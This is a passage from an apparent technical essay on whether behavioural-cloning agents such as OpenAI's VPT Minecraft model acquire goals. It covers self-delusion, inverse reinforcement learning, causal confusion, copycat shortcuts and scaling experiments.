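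The mistake shows up clearly in the formulas. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the agent observes afterwards. Someone watching the expert should reason that

$$p(\theta\mid a,o)\propto p(\theta)\,p(a\mid\theta)\,p(o\mid\theta,a).$$

An agent that chose $a$ without knowing $\theta$ should leave out $p(a\mid\theta)$, because its choice carries no information about $\theta$:

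$$p(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto p(\theta)\,p(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action the agent itself took. Ortega and colleagues call the error a *self-delusion*. VPT's policy doesn't receive its own key presses as input, but the frames show most of their effects, so it could make the same error.

Feedback doesn't always correct a self-delusion. In a second example from Ortega and colleagues, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others pay out 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. When the imitator plays machine 3, it treats its own choice as 6-to-1 evidence that machine 3 is best, since the expert would be six times as likely to play that machine if it were best. If the machine then pays nothing, that is 3-to-1 evidence against. The combined odds are still 2 to 1 in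 favour, so the imitator ends up more confident that machine 3 is best than it was before it played and lost.

Ortega and colleagues published three sample runs of 20 rounds. In one, the imitator played machine 3 almost every time and won only five rounds, although machine 1 was the best. In another it settled on machine 2, and in the third it happened to settle on the best one. When they corrected the formula so that the imitator learned only from the payouts, it tried more machines and ended up mostly playing the best one in all three runs.

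Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar test for 2,000 rounds, comparing a learner trained only on recordings with one that could practise during training. At some settings the first learner picked a machine at random and kept playing it, so it was right in only one game in five. A small change in the settings could decide whether it failed this way or succeeded. The learner that practised matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Swamy and colleagues call the repetition *latching* and note that driving systems trained by imitation have shown it with steering and braking.

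The same thing could happen in Minecraft. A player who found a cave earlier in a recording might walk straight back to it. The VPT team's filter cut videos into segments, some only a few seconds long, so the clip in the training data may not include the discovery. If an agent trained on such clips happens to set off in a straight line, its recent frames look like those of a player who knows the way. It may then keep walking even if there is nothing ahead, whereas a lost person would stop and look around.

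Players also get information from sound, such as hearing a zombie behind them, but the VPT network was trained only on images. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) discusses a similar case, in which a system trained on video imitates drivers who could hear car horns. Imitation can sometimes succeed despite the missing information, and the paper gives a procedure for deciding when it can, provided one knows which variables affect which.

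Ortega and colleagues point out that a self-delusion would remain even with recordings of every possible sequence of events, because the expert's knowledge shaped all of them. They conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". One fix is to let the agent act and have an expert say what they would have done at each point. VPT's cloning stage did not include this step.

The problem is probably small when the relevant information is on the screen. A player chopping a tree knows little about the tree that the agent can't see, and Ortega and colleagues expect delusions to be negligible in such cases. Searching for caves or diamonds seems riskier. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) extends the theory to hidden facts that change over time and that the expert only partly knows, which is closer to a player's situation underground.

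### Working backwards to a reward

Behavioural cloning leaves any goals implicit, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover them as an explicit reward function. If this succeeds, an agent can maximise that reward in a new world, perhaps through actions the demonstrator never took. This raises the question of whether the method could determine what Minecraft players want, or what a clone of them wants.

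Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally and asked which rewards would make the observed behaviour optimal. There are always many. Someone who chops trees might value logs, planks, or the chopping itself. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule of thumb excludes the zero reward but can still pick the wrong reward.

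Watching a player in different circumstances helps to identify the player's purpose. A player who values planks and one who values chopping behave alike in a forest, but not in a village with planks in a chest. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that, if the training environments differ in the right way, an inferred reward will work in new ones even when the demonstrator's exact reward remains unknown. The player's beliefs also complicate the inference. Someone who digs in an odd place may want something odd, or may want diamonds and be wrong about where they are. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour can narrow down an agent's beliefs about the world, and what that leaves uncertain about its actions in new situations.

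Real players also make mistakes, which makes their purpose harder to infer from their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants. The *planner* $p$ turns those wants into behaviour, including any biases and errors, so the person's policy is $\pi=p(R)$. Even an observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly must still infer both $p$ and $R$, and any reward function fits $\pi$ when paired with a suitable planner.

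Consider a player who usually makes good progress towards diamonds but sometimes gets lost. All of the following descriptions predict exactly the same behaviour:

| What the player wants | How the player chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Diamonds | Fairly sensibly, with some mistakes |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule for every situation, regardless of any wants |
| To do, in each situation, exactly what they in fact do | Always takes the most rewarding action |
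| To avoid diamonds | Reliably works against their own wants, with some mistakes |

According to the second description, the player has no goal. Armstrong and Mindermann write this description as the pair $(p_\pi,0)$, where $p_\pi$ produces the policy $\pi$ whatever the reward. If this description fits a human player perfectly, then we can't conclude that a cloned agent lacks goals just because a similar description fits it.

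A preference for simple explanations won't reliably pick out the sensible description of a player, even though the odd ones would seem contrived to most people. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program for the player's policy, adding "and wants nothing" takes only a few more lines. The sensible description takes a lot of information to write because it has to specify which of the player's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Describing the reversed player, who wants to avoid diamonds, takes little more than two added minus signs.

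Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a weak point in this result. They prove that the odd descriptions are close to the simplest possible, but they only conjecture that the sensible one isn't. Human behaviour comes from brains, and the shortest program that reproduces it might well contain wants and biases. The "wants nothing" description would then be slightly longer, because it would have to contain that whole program and then discard the wants. Few physicists worry about similarly odd rivals to the laws of physics, such as an empty starting state plus a law that lists everything that ever happens. Still, this reply only shows that simplicity might be enough to pick out the sensible description. The description of the reversed player would remain so close to it in length that the choice of programming language could decide which is shorter.

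Armstrong and Mindermann answer that observers need assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else was trying to do. Researchers often assume that people are more likely to take an action the better it serves their goal. Such assumptions let an observer infer a reward, but if an assumption is wrong, the inferred reward may be wrong too.

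A clone can still predict players well. The cloning loss depends only on the final probabilities, so a network can reach a low loss with any internal division of the players into types. So the categories it finds, if it finds any, needn't correspond to "wants a house" or "wants tools" as a person would understand them.

### Inferring a goal and then pursuing it

Some recent systems have separate parts for working out the demonstrator's goal and for reaching it. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, first let an agent practise reaching goals that it sets itself, with no demonstrations and no outside reward. The agent then sees a single demonstration, infers which situation the demonstrator was trying to reach, and uses its own skills to get there. The inference follows

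$$p(g\mid\tau)\propto p(g)\,\exp\!\Big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t)-\log Z_g\Big),$$

where $\tau$ is the demonstration, $r_g(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward that its step $t$ would earn if $g$ were the goal, and $Z_g$ corrects for how easy that reward is to earn.

Without the correction, a method might infer that a player digging for diamonds wanted the dirt they collected on the way. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method without this correction systematically misidentifies what the demonstrator was doing. Their method outperformed earlier ones on standard simulated control tasks. It avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that the demonstrator has a goal, that the goal can be described as reaching a particular situation, and that the demonstrator pursues it fairly well.

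Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, did something similar with a robot arm. From one to three demonstrations, a model that handles images and text proposes short programs describing what the person might have intended, such as putting the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size. A planning system then checks how sensible the demonstrated movements would have been if each program were right. The robot uses the best program to plan for a scene with different objects. With one demonstration, it succeeded 34 percentage points more often than systems that planned with a similar model but didn't test intentions this way. With three, the advantage was 28 points.

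In both systems, a researcher can inspect the inferred goal, replace it, and see the behaviour change. If the inference is wrong, the agent will competently pursue the wrong goal. VPT has no separate place for a goal. Its only input is the frames so far, and Baker and colleagues note that they couldn't ask these models to perform a specific task. Any goal the foundation model has would have to be somewhere in the activity of a network trained only to predict the next action.

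## How actions can be predicted without any purpose, and what more data changes

A network can lower its cloning loss by inferring what a player wants. It can also use any other clue that tends to accompany an action, and some clues are much easier to learn than a purpose. If those clues predict actions well enough, better goal inference would lower the loss very little.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The images it receives show the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. People hold the brake for many frames, so the light is already on in nearly every frame where the driver is braking. The network can therefore predict braking very well from the light alone, which is far easier to detect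 than a pedestrian.

Then the network takes over the car. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the brake light on the dashboard is off because nobody has braked yet. The network relies on that light, so it doesn't brake. The light therefore stays off, and the network doesn't brake in the next frame either. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on seeing the pedestrian, and it drives well.

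Testing the first network on more recordings wouldn't reveal the fault, because a person is driving in those too and the light still accompanies braking. The light stops being a reliable sign that a person would brake only when the network's own actions determine whether it comes on. Treating a side effect of the driver's last action as the cause of the next one is called *causal confusion*. In the recordings, $p(\text{brake}\mid\text{light})$ is high, but $p(\text{brake}\mid\mathrm{do}(\text{light}))$ is low, since a driver wouldn't brake just because somebody had switched on the light by hand.

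De Haan and colleagues tested this by training pairs of networks on simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and the Atari game Pong. One network in each pair also received the demonstrator's previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small symbol in the picture. Both networks predicted unseen recordings with almost no error. In Pong, the network that received the previous action predicted the recordings better than the other network but played worse. As the number of demonstrations grew, the networks without the previous action approached the demonstrator's score. The networks with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did.

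A clue that occurs naturally in the data can have the same effect. In an earlier experiment that de Haan and colleagues reanalysed, researchers trained two networks to drive in the game Grand Theft Auto V and gave one of them the car's past positions. That network predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but as in Pong, the extra information improved prediction and made performance worse.

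When a Minecraft player attacks, the screen shows their hand swinging, much as a brake light comes on when a driver brakes. The VPT team left this animation in the frames, so a network could learn to attack when it sees a swinging hand. NitroGen's videos contained an even plainer cue, the on-screen controller from which software read the player's actions. Magne and colleagues covered it during training so that the network couldn't learn to read actions from it. Two years before VPT, *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020) had already listed this problem, causal confusion, among behavioural cloning's known weaknesses.

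De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to train one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, and then find out which subset to trust. They identified that subset by asking the expert what to do in selected situations, or by letting the network act and measuring its reward. Both methods add information that recordings don't contain.

### Repeating the last action

A year later, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that many cases of causal confusion involve the same clue, the previous action. They describe a driver who waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action gets every frame right except the one where the light changes, but if it drove the car itself, it would wait at the light forever.

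This *copycat problem* arises when actions change slowly and the network can work out the last one from what it sees. Both conditions hold in Minecraft. Suppose a player alternates between attacking and not attacking, and holds each for 60 frames on average (an invented figure, but about what it takes to break a log). A predictor that knows only the last action gives "same again" a probability of 59/60. Its average loss is

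$$-\tfrac{59}{60}\log\tfrac{59}{60}-\tfrac{1}{60}\log\tfrac{1}{60}\approx 0.085,$$

compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. Everything else the network might learn about when to attack, from the look of the block to the plan for a house, can save at most the remaining 0.085.

But this predictor would play poorly, because it would release the button at random. Only 37% of its presses would last the 60 frames needed to break a log. An agent that breaks logs reliably must therefore be using more information than its last action, although seeing that the block is still there would be enough.

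To look for copycats, Wen and colleagues cloned simulated demonstrators on six robot-control tasks, giving each clone the two latest observations. They then trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. On all six tasks, it predicted the clone's actions more accurately than the demonstrator's. For a simulated humanoid, the error was nearly 40 times smaller for the clone. The more repetitive a clone was compared with its demonstrator, the worse it tended to perform. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed straight when it should have bent, and some clones of a running robot never started moving.

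Wen and colleagues reduced the problem by training the network to discard information about the previous action unless it also helped to predict the new one. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) found an alternative that worked better with camera images. One part of their network learns to predict only the *change* in action, $a_t-a_{t-1}$, from the recent past. Repeating the last action doesn't help predict the change, so this part has to detect the events that make a driver act differently. A second part chooses the action by combining the first part's output with the current image.

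Copying the previous action has some use, because people do hold keys down. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) found that a game-playing network given its past actions as input held keys for longer and moved more like a person than a version that saw only the screen. This input worked less well in Malyshau's *Cortex* (2026), which used a small network to play the shooting game Quake. The previous action made the next one so easy to predict that the agent tended to get stuck repeating whatever it was doing. Hiding the previous action half the time during training reduced this problem but didn't make the agent play better overall.

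### Why early Minecraft clones stood still

Some early VPT clones did nothing in over 95% of frames, while people did nothing in 35%. The clones seem to have been repeating their previous action. Idle frames come in long runs, so after one idle frame another is very likely. Standing still also leaves the picture almost unchanged, so little new appears that might prompt the agent to move.

A tiny error in prediction could produce such a large change in behaviour. Suppose that people's pauses last three seconds on average, which means that a player who is idle has a 1 in 60 chance of resuming in the next frame. If a clone starts pauses as often as people do but puts the chance of resuming at about 1 in 2,100, its pauses last nearly two minutes and it is idle 95% of the time. On recordings of people, this mistake would add only about 0.015 to the average loss per frame. (The three seconds are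 invented; the two percentages are the VPT team's.)

Other explanations fit as well. The screen rarely shows why a player has stopped. The player may be waiting for a furnace and about to move when the iron is ready, or may have gone for a glass of water and be away for a while. An agent that treats its own stillness as evidence about "the player" could conclude that the player has left, a self-delusion like the one in the prize-box example. The team's original method of predicting each key separately may also have contributed. In the earlier example of players who either attack or drop an item, it would leave all four keys unpressed in 1 of every 16 samples, although every player did one or the other.

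The VPT team didn't test these explanations against each other, but it did compare four treatments of the idle frames in its data: keeping all of them, removing all of them, removing only runs of three or more, and removing only runs of 21 or more. Filtering generally raised the agents' crafting rates. Removing runs of three or more worked slightly better than removing every idle frame, but the team found this after training its largest models. The result fits the copying explanation, since a network wouldn't learn to stay idle from short pauses, but the differences were small and each treatment had only one training run.

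Magne and colleagues had the same problem with 71,000 hours of raw video from many games. They kept only segments in which the player was doing something at least half the time, and discarded the other 45% of the footage.

A network that inferred that the player had stepped away from the keyboard would also stand still, and that would be a sensible inference about a person, so the idle clones are weak evidence that cloning ignores purpose. The later clones' activity is equally weak evidence that they had a purpose, because it came partly from the researchers' choice of which stretches of human behaviour to train the network on.

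### When more data removes a shortcut

More data should help if it contains enough moments at which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Yue and colleagues tested this with a toy version of the brake-light problem. At each step, a small network learned whether there was an obstacle, whether the brake light was on from the step before, and the values of three random numbers that meant nothing. It trained only on correct driving, which means braking exactly when there is an obstacle. They scored it by

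$$c=\log p(\text{brake}\mid\text{obstacle, no light})-\log p(\text{brake}\mid\text{light, no obstacle}),$$

which is infinite for a perfect driver and negative for one that mostly follows the light.

Every network with at least one nonlinear layer came close to the correct rule, and deeper networks did so faster. A purely linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule solves the problem. So a network may fail to learn a simple rule that it could easily represent, and its design affects which rule it learns.

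The correct rule could be learned because the brake light doesn't always match the right action, even in flawless driving. The light is off when an obstacle first appears and still on just after it has gone. If obstacles and gaps each last ten steps, following the light is wrong one step in ten, and each error adds to the loss. More training on such data therefore keeps penalising reliance on the light.

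Some shortcuts never give the wrong answer in the training data. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) studied robots that learn to pick things up from successful demonstrations, in which closing the gripper always leads to lifting. A robot can learn from these to lift whenever its gripper has closed, without checking whether it is holding anything. They fine-tuned an existing robot model on such demonstrations, and in 50 trials the robot failed 82% of the time when its gripper had closed on nothing.

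Liu and colleagues express the problem as $I(d;e\mid s)$, the information that the evidence $e$ (whether there is an object in the gripper) adds about the decision $d$ (whether to lift) once the network has the shortcut $s$ (whether the gripper has closed). If the demonstrations contain no failed grasps, this quantity is zero, and adding more successful demonstrations doesn't change it. When they added recordings of random movements and failed attempts, each labelled with what the robot was actually doing, the failure rate fell to 44%. With two further changes to the training data, it fell to 24%.

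For Minecraft, the content of the 70,000 hours of video therefore matters at least as much as the amount. A network can learn to consider whether it needs wood from videos of players who walk past trees because they are carrying enough logs, but not from videos in which players always chop a tree when they are close to it. Real players sometimes chop nearby trees and sometimes walk past them because they have enough wood, so the videos contain some of the right evidence, but nobody has counted how often each happens.

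### What larger models and datasets did

The main scaling study of this kind for games is also by Yue and colleagues. They recorded over 8,300 hours of experienced people playing more than 40 games, including Minecraft, along with every key press and mouse movement. They then trained networks of four sizes, from 150 million to 1.2 billion weights, on 6% to 100% of a subset of about 7,000 hours. Prediction improved smoothly with more data. For the largest network, each doubling of the data removed about 15% of the error that more data could still remove.

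They also wanted to know whether the networks were watching the screen or just continuing their own past actions. Their *causality score* compares a network's predictions before and after random frames in its input have been replaced by frames from other scenes in the same game:

$$\text{score}(f)=\sum \mathrm{KL}\big(f(o,a),\,f(\tilde o,a)\big).$$

Here $f$ gives the network's action probabilities, $o$ is the original sequence of frames, $\tilde o$ is the altered one and $a$ is the history of actions, which stays the same. The *KL divergence* measures how much the predictions changed. A pure copycat would ignore the swapped frames and score zero. The score generally rose with the size of the network and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames.

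This is good evidence that scale weakens one form of copying in networks that receive their past actions directly. It is weaker evidence about the brake light, which is part of the picture. A network that braked because the light was on would react strongly to swapped frames and could score well. The score also kept rising after networks had begun to overfit and their predictions on new recordings had stopped improving. Liu and colleagues use a stricter measure for robots, which rewards a network for changing its action when the relevant evidence changes and penalises it for reacting to anything irrelevant.

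Better prediction also didn't reliably bring better play:

| What the researchers increased | Prediction of recorded actions | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues: about ten times more video, with inferred actions | Better | Raters did not clearly prefer it |
| Malyshau: four times more distinct training clips from Quake | Score rose from 0.588 to 0.598 out of 1 | No improvement visible in four runs |

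The first of these comparisons is the closest to VPT's own recipe, since an inverse dynamics model supplied the actions. Yue and colleagues suspect that the extra videos, many of them from unrelated games, taught the network movements that looked out of place. Larger networks did do better when trained on the recorded play, and raters who didn't know which was which preferred the one with 1.2 billion weights. (The raters were the researchers themselves, and they judged the best of three attempts.)

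Performance stayed even flatter as data grew in Klask, a table game in which two players move magnetic pegs from under the board to knock a ball into each other's goal. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, cloned a computer player using 80,000 to 5 million steps of its play (roughly 27 minutes to 28 hours). With 60 times more data, the share of variance in the player's moves that the clone could predict rose from 0.44 to 0.67, but the clone's results stayed about 0.015 goals per round below the original player's. Sohm and colleagues attribute this to *covariate shift*, in which small errors take the clone into positions that the demonstrations don't cover, where it hasn't learned to recover. The network had only two layers of 64 units and imitated a program trained by reinforcement learning, so the plateau may not apply to large networks that imitate people.

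More data alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, however. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, wrote programs that move a simulated robot arm with some of the irregularities of human movement, to generate as many demonstrations as they liked. On one task, a network trained on 50,000 demonstrations did slightly worse than one trained on 10,000 of the same kind, and making the networks four times larger didn't remove the difference. One possible explanation is that overfitting helps a network succeed by making it follow the nearest recorded movement more closely, which keeps it in familiar situations.

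On two of the tasks, networks that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, even with an endless supply of new demonstrations. Networks that chose 25 actions at once and carried them all out before receiving a new observation did much better. An agent can evidently become more competent by checking the results of its actions less often, so competence is an unreliable sign that it is steering towards an outcome. VPT chooses a new action in every frame, but unlike these networks it has a memory of earlier frames, so it might not fail in the same way.

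NitroGen tested whether cloning play from a wide range of games helps with a new one. Magne and colleagues trained a network on 40,000 hours of play, leaving out one game, and then trained it further on that game. They compared it with an identical network trained only on the new game. The widely quoted 52% gain in task completion is relative and comes from the best case, combat in a 3D action game with 30 hours of data. Navigation improved by 25%, and tasks specific to that game by only 5%. On a second game, the average gain was 10%.

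This pattern suggests that the network learned ways of fighting and moving that are common to many games. General goals such as "defeat the enemy" could also carry over, but the experiment can't separate them from general skills. The team chose tasks in which the opening picture makes clear what to do, and describes NitroGen as a model that reacts to what is currently on screen and can't plan far ahead.

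These agents have done worse in longer tests. Malyshau gave NitroGen and the smallest of Yue and colleagues' networks five two-minute attempts each at the first level of Quake, and neither finished it. His own specialised network failed in all 40 of its attempts. Five attempts are very few, however, and NitroGen had to use improvised controls with no jump button.

### Reacting to the right thing without a goal

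The perfect driver in the toy problem has an infinite causality score, yet its driving is a textbook habit, because it reacts only to obstacles and has no destination. A Minecraft agent could likewise attack because it sees a tree trunk, ignore its own swinging hand, and still keep chopping when its inventory is full of logs. Errors of perception are a separate issue. The later diamond-pickaxe agent can mistake a villager for a tree, but that alone doesn't show whether it was trying to get wood.

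Training at a larger scale might still give a network goals eventually. As the network learns the easy clues, players' purposes should account for more of its remaining error. But the causality score only measures whether the network uses the frames, and a player's purpose may not be visible in them.

A network can match a player's actions closely and still miss what the player is trying to do. Yue and colleagues tested their networks in a Quake maze where the player has to press three red buttons on the walls to open a door. Without instructions, the networks consistently failed to press all three. The researchers expected this, because skipping a button makes very little difference to how closely an agent's movements match an expert's. The buttons are the player's reason for being in that part of the maze, but pressing them takes up only a few of the thousands of frames used to compute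 the cloning loss.

The networks had also learned to follow short written instructions, and adding "press the red button" raised their success rate substantially. So they were able to press the buttons but lacked something to make them do it. The instruction may have given them the goal of opening the door, or it may only have strengthened a link between red buttons and pressing. To help distinguish these possibilities, researchers could start the agent in the same maze with the door already open, giving it no instruction in one condition and "get through the door" in another. An agent trying to get through would not need to press the buttons.

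## What the Minecraft model did before reinforcement learning

Baker and colleagues tested what imitation alone had produced by placing the foundation model in new survival worlds with an empty inventory and letting it play for an hour at a time. Across 2,500 of these games, it chopped trees and sometimes turned the logs into planks, sticks or a crafting table. It also swam, killed zombies at night, hunted and ate animals, made dyes from flowers, and took rare items from village chests. It gained height by pillar jumping, which means repeatedly jumping and placing a block underfoot.

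Much of this looks purposeful, such as hunting an animal and then eating it, which links two different actions. But the model may have been copying players in the videos, who also eat after hunting. Hunting more when its hunger bar was low would have been better evidence that the model hunted to get food, but the team didn't report whether it did.

The model did little with its wood. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors, and got no further towards making tools.

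In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) later counted how many of 1,000 hour-long games produced each item. They tested the foundation model, the early-game model and two clones of their own. The clones learned directly from stretches of the contractors' recordings in which the player completed a useful step, such as mining a log or making a furnace. One clone learned from the screen alone. The other also received a label naming the step, and during the test a fixed list of steps guided it towards a diamond.

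| Item obtained | Foundation model | Early-game model | Clone without step labels | Clone with step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 82% | 84% | 71% | 97% |
| Planks | 31% | 65% | 69% | 96% |
| Crafting table | 1.7% | 4.7% | 64% | 94% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0% | 0% | 34% | 87% |
| Stone pickaxe | 0% | 0% | 8.8% | 54% |

The foundation model's 1.7% is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.19 tables per game, which would require an average of about 11 tables in each game that had any. The model may make tables in batches, since holding the shift key while crafting makes as many copies as the materials allow. The two teams may also have tested under different conditions.

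### Purpose, skill or persistence

The foundation model might stop at planks because making tools isn't its goal, because it can't use the crafting screen, or because it starts working toward a tool and then abandons that goal.

The clone without step labels suggests that skill is part of the answer. It also learned only from recordings, yet nearly as many of its games produced a table as produced planks, so imitation doesn't always leave an agent stuck at planks. This clone had sharper images than VPT, whose 128 by 128 pixels were the fewest at which Baker and colleagues could still make out the crafting screen. It also trained on the keys that players actually pressed, while VPT trained on estimates of them. However, Hafner and colleagues had selected recordings in which players completed useful steps, so those players may also have been more single-minded than the people in VPT's web videos.

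Step labels, which specify what to do next, raised the success rate for stone pickaxes from 8.8% to 54%. They also cut the average time to the first log from 11.9 minutes to 1.8, counting only games in which the clone got a log. Chopping a tree takes a few seconds, so the clone without labels probably spent most of the extra ten minutes doing other things. The labels may also have made the skills easier to learn, so clearer direction may not explain the whole gain.

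We can't tell from the labels whether the agent lacked the goal of getting a pickaxe or kept forgetting it. The list always showed the agent which step it was on, which would help in either case.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about persistence. In its system, Mirror, a video model predicts how the next 1.6 seconds of play should look, and a second network chooses actions to match. The video model learned from VPT's contractor recordings. When the agent repeatedly failed at a step, the video model often switched to predicting the next one, even if the skipped step was necessary. This was probably because people in the recordings usually succeed after a few attempts, so the model learned to predict that the next step would follow soon. Ryu and colleagues largely prevented the problem by making the stated step influence the predictions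 more strongly.

Ryu and colleagues also tested whether a VPT clone could learn from its failures within a game. They had it try to escape from a lake of lava, and returned it to the starting point each time it died. Keeping the network's stored activity from one attempt to the next didn't clearly help, and may have hurt. Mirror escaped only 3% of the time when it started each attempt afresh, but improved when it kept its history. The test used only one unusual scene, but it suggests that VPT's memory does little to help it change a failing approach.

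A more direct test would start the foundation model with planks in its inventory and measure how its chance of making a table changes over time. If the model starts with the goal of making tools but soon loses that goal, it should make most of its tables in the first few seconds, whereas an agent that never had the goal should make them at a low, roughly steady rate. Hafner and colleagues found that the foundation model took an average of 25 minutes to get its first planks and 41 minutes to get its first table, again counting only games in which it got the item. Those delays fit a low, steady rate, but short-lived attempts that begin at random moments could also produce them.

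### Training on openings and houses

Baker and colleagues then continued the cloning on two narrower sets of recordings. One was the web videos of new worlds used to train the early-game model. The other was about 420 hours of contractors building a basic house from materials such as wood, dirt and sand.

| Compared with the foundation model | After early-game videos | After house recordings |
|---|---|---|
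| Logs | 4.3 times as many | 7 times as many |
| Planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times | 213 times |
| New behaviour | None seen | Wooden tools, mining cobblestone, stone tools |

The early-game result is slightly odd, because the foundation model had already trained on all of those videos. An ideal predictor placed in a new world with an empty inventory would already act like a player who has just started, so the extra training should have changed little, at least at first. The large increase in logs collected suggests that the foundation model wasn't fully using the new world and empty inventory as signs of what a player would want.

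But the early-game videos stop after five minutes, while the test lasted an hour. A model that has specialised in openings might keep collecting wood long after a player would have moved on, so the higher counts could reflect a stronger habit as easily as a clearer purpose. The footage also seems to have encouraged wandering. *GROOT* (2023), which introduces another Minecraft agent, attributes the early-game model's good results on exploration tasks to the footage's exploratory character.

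The house recordings changed the model far more. If the 213-fold increase applies to the foundation model's average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, the new model made about 40 an hour. That would take around 160 planks, or 40 logs. A player building a house doesn't need 40 tables, since one can make any number of tools and the player can carry it along.

Making so many tables would look like a habit that continues after it has served its purpose. Many contractors began with two minutes of toolmaking, and a model that kept repeating this, making one table each time, would make 30 tables in an hour. But the average could also come from a few large batches made with the shift key, which would be a clumsy use of the controls and little evidence about purpose. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking how often the model makes a table when it already has one in its inventory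 or in view.

The contractors all had the same assignment, to build a house, and they made tools for that purpose. The model trained on their recordings learned to make the tools, but OpenAI reports only that it sometimes built "rudimentary" shelters. Baker and colleagues had chosen this data to improve early skills such as making crafting tables, and they didn't measure how often the model finished a house.

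The model may have learned to make tools better than it learned to build houses simply because toolmaking is easier to copy. Players make a pickaxe in much the same way every time, while houses differ in shape, material and location. Toolmaking also comes at the start, before the agent's own mistakes have led it into situations very unlike those in the recordings. The missing houses therefore don't prove that the model lacked the goal of building one, but they do show that an agent can learn the steps towards a goal without reliably reaching the goal that all its demonstrators shared.

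Later results on other tasks are similar. Ryu and colleagues report that a fine-tuned VPT clone found a cave in 27% of attempts but never made a waterfall, an animal pen or a village house. People succeeded at least 95% of the time on each task. There were only 11 test worlds, so the 27% represents three successes. Ryu and colleagues attribute the failures on longer tasks to the agent drifting into situations unlike its training data, which is more a problem of skill than of purpose.

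A model can also keep an old habit after training for a new task. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023) describes VPT clones that were trained further to find caves but still quite often began by chopping a tree. Wood is useful for exploring a cave, but the task was only to find one. The researchers attribute the behavior to the small number of recordings used for the extra training.

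Clones are especially likely to miss short but essential actions. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) describes an earlier Minecraft clone that learned to go near waterfalls but seldom made one. The organisers suggest this was because pouring the water took up only a tiny fraction of the demonstrators' actions. This clone wasn't based on VPT, but it failed in much the same way as the Quake agents that skipped the red buttons.

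### More video and larger networks

Models trained on more video carried out longer sequences of useful actions. Baker and colleagues trained models on between one hour and the full 70,000 hours of play. Only those trained on more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables. After further training on the house recordings, the models first trained on the most video made tables and wooden tools at far higher rates, and only the model trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools.

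Gradual improvement in separate skills can produce this kind of jump, so it need not mean that the model has acquired the purpose of making tools. Suppose, using invented success rates, that a stone pickaxe requires six steps and the agent completes each one half the time. It then gets the pickaxe in $0.5^6$, or 1.6%, of attempts. If each step becomes 90% reliable, the figure rises to 53%. A test that records only the final item would show almost no success at first and then what looks like a sudden new ability.

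The models differed in more than the amount of video they trained on. Those trained on up to 1,000 hours learned from contractors' gameplay, and the others learned from web videos with estimated actions. The model trained on all 70,000 hours was also about seven times larger than the rest, so its size may have helped it make stone tools.

In a separate comparison, the team trained networks with 71 million, 248 million and 500 million weights on the web videos. The largest was best at predicting actions in web videos it hadn't trained on, but the smallest played best and even made a few wooden tools. After further training on the house recordings, the order reversed, and the largest played best.

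Baker and colleagues suspect that the larger networks had adapted too closely to the look of web videos. The test game used the same software as the contractors' recordings, so its images may have differed slightly from those in the web videos. The larger networks were at first worse than the smaller ones at predicting contractors' actions, which supports this explanation. After only a little training on the house recordings, they predicted those actions best, even in other contractor recordings they had never trained on. The team calls the evidence inconclusive and trained each network only once.

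If this explanation is right, the foundation model had learned more than its play showed. Its training results also suggest this. Its play stopped improving about a third of the way through training, but versions saved later still did better than earlier ones after further training on the house recordings. The lack of tools in the foundation model's play is therefore weak evidence that it had learned nothing about making them. We also can't infer much from it about whether the model had any purpose, because an agent that misreads the screen might fail whatever its purpose.

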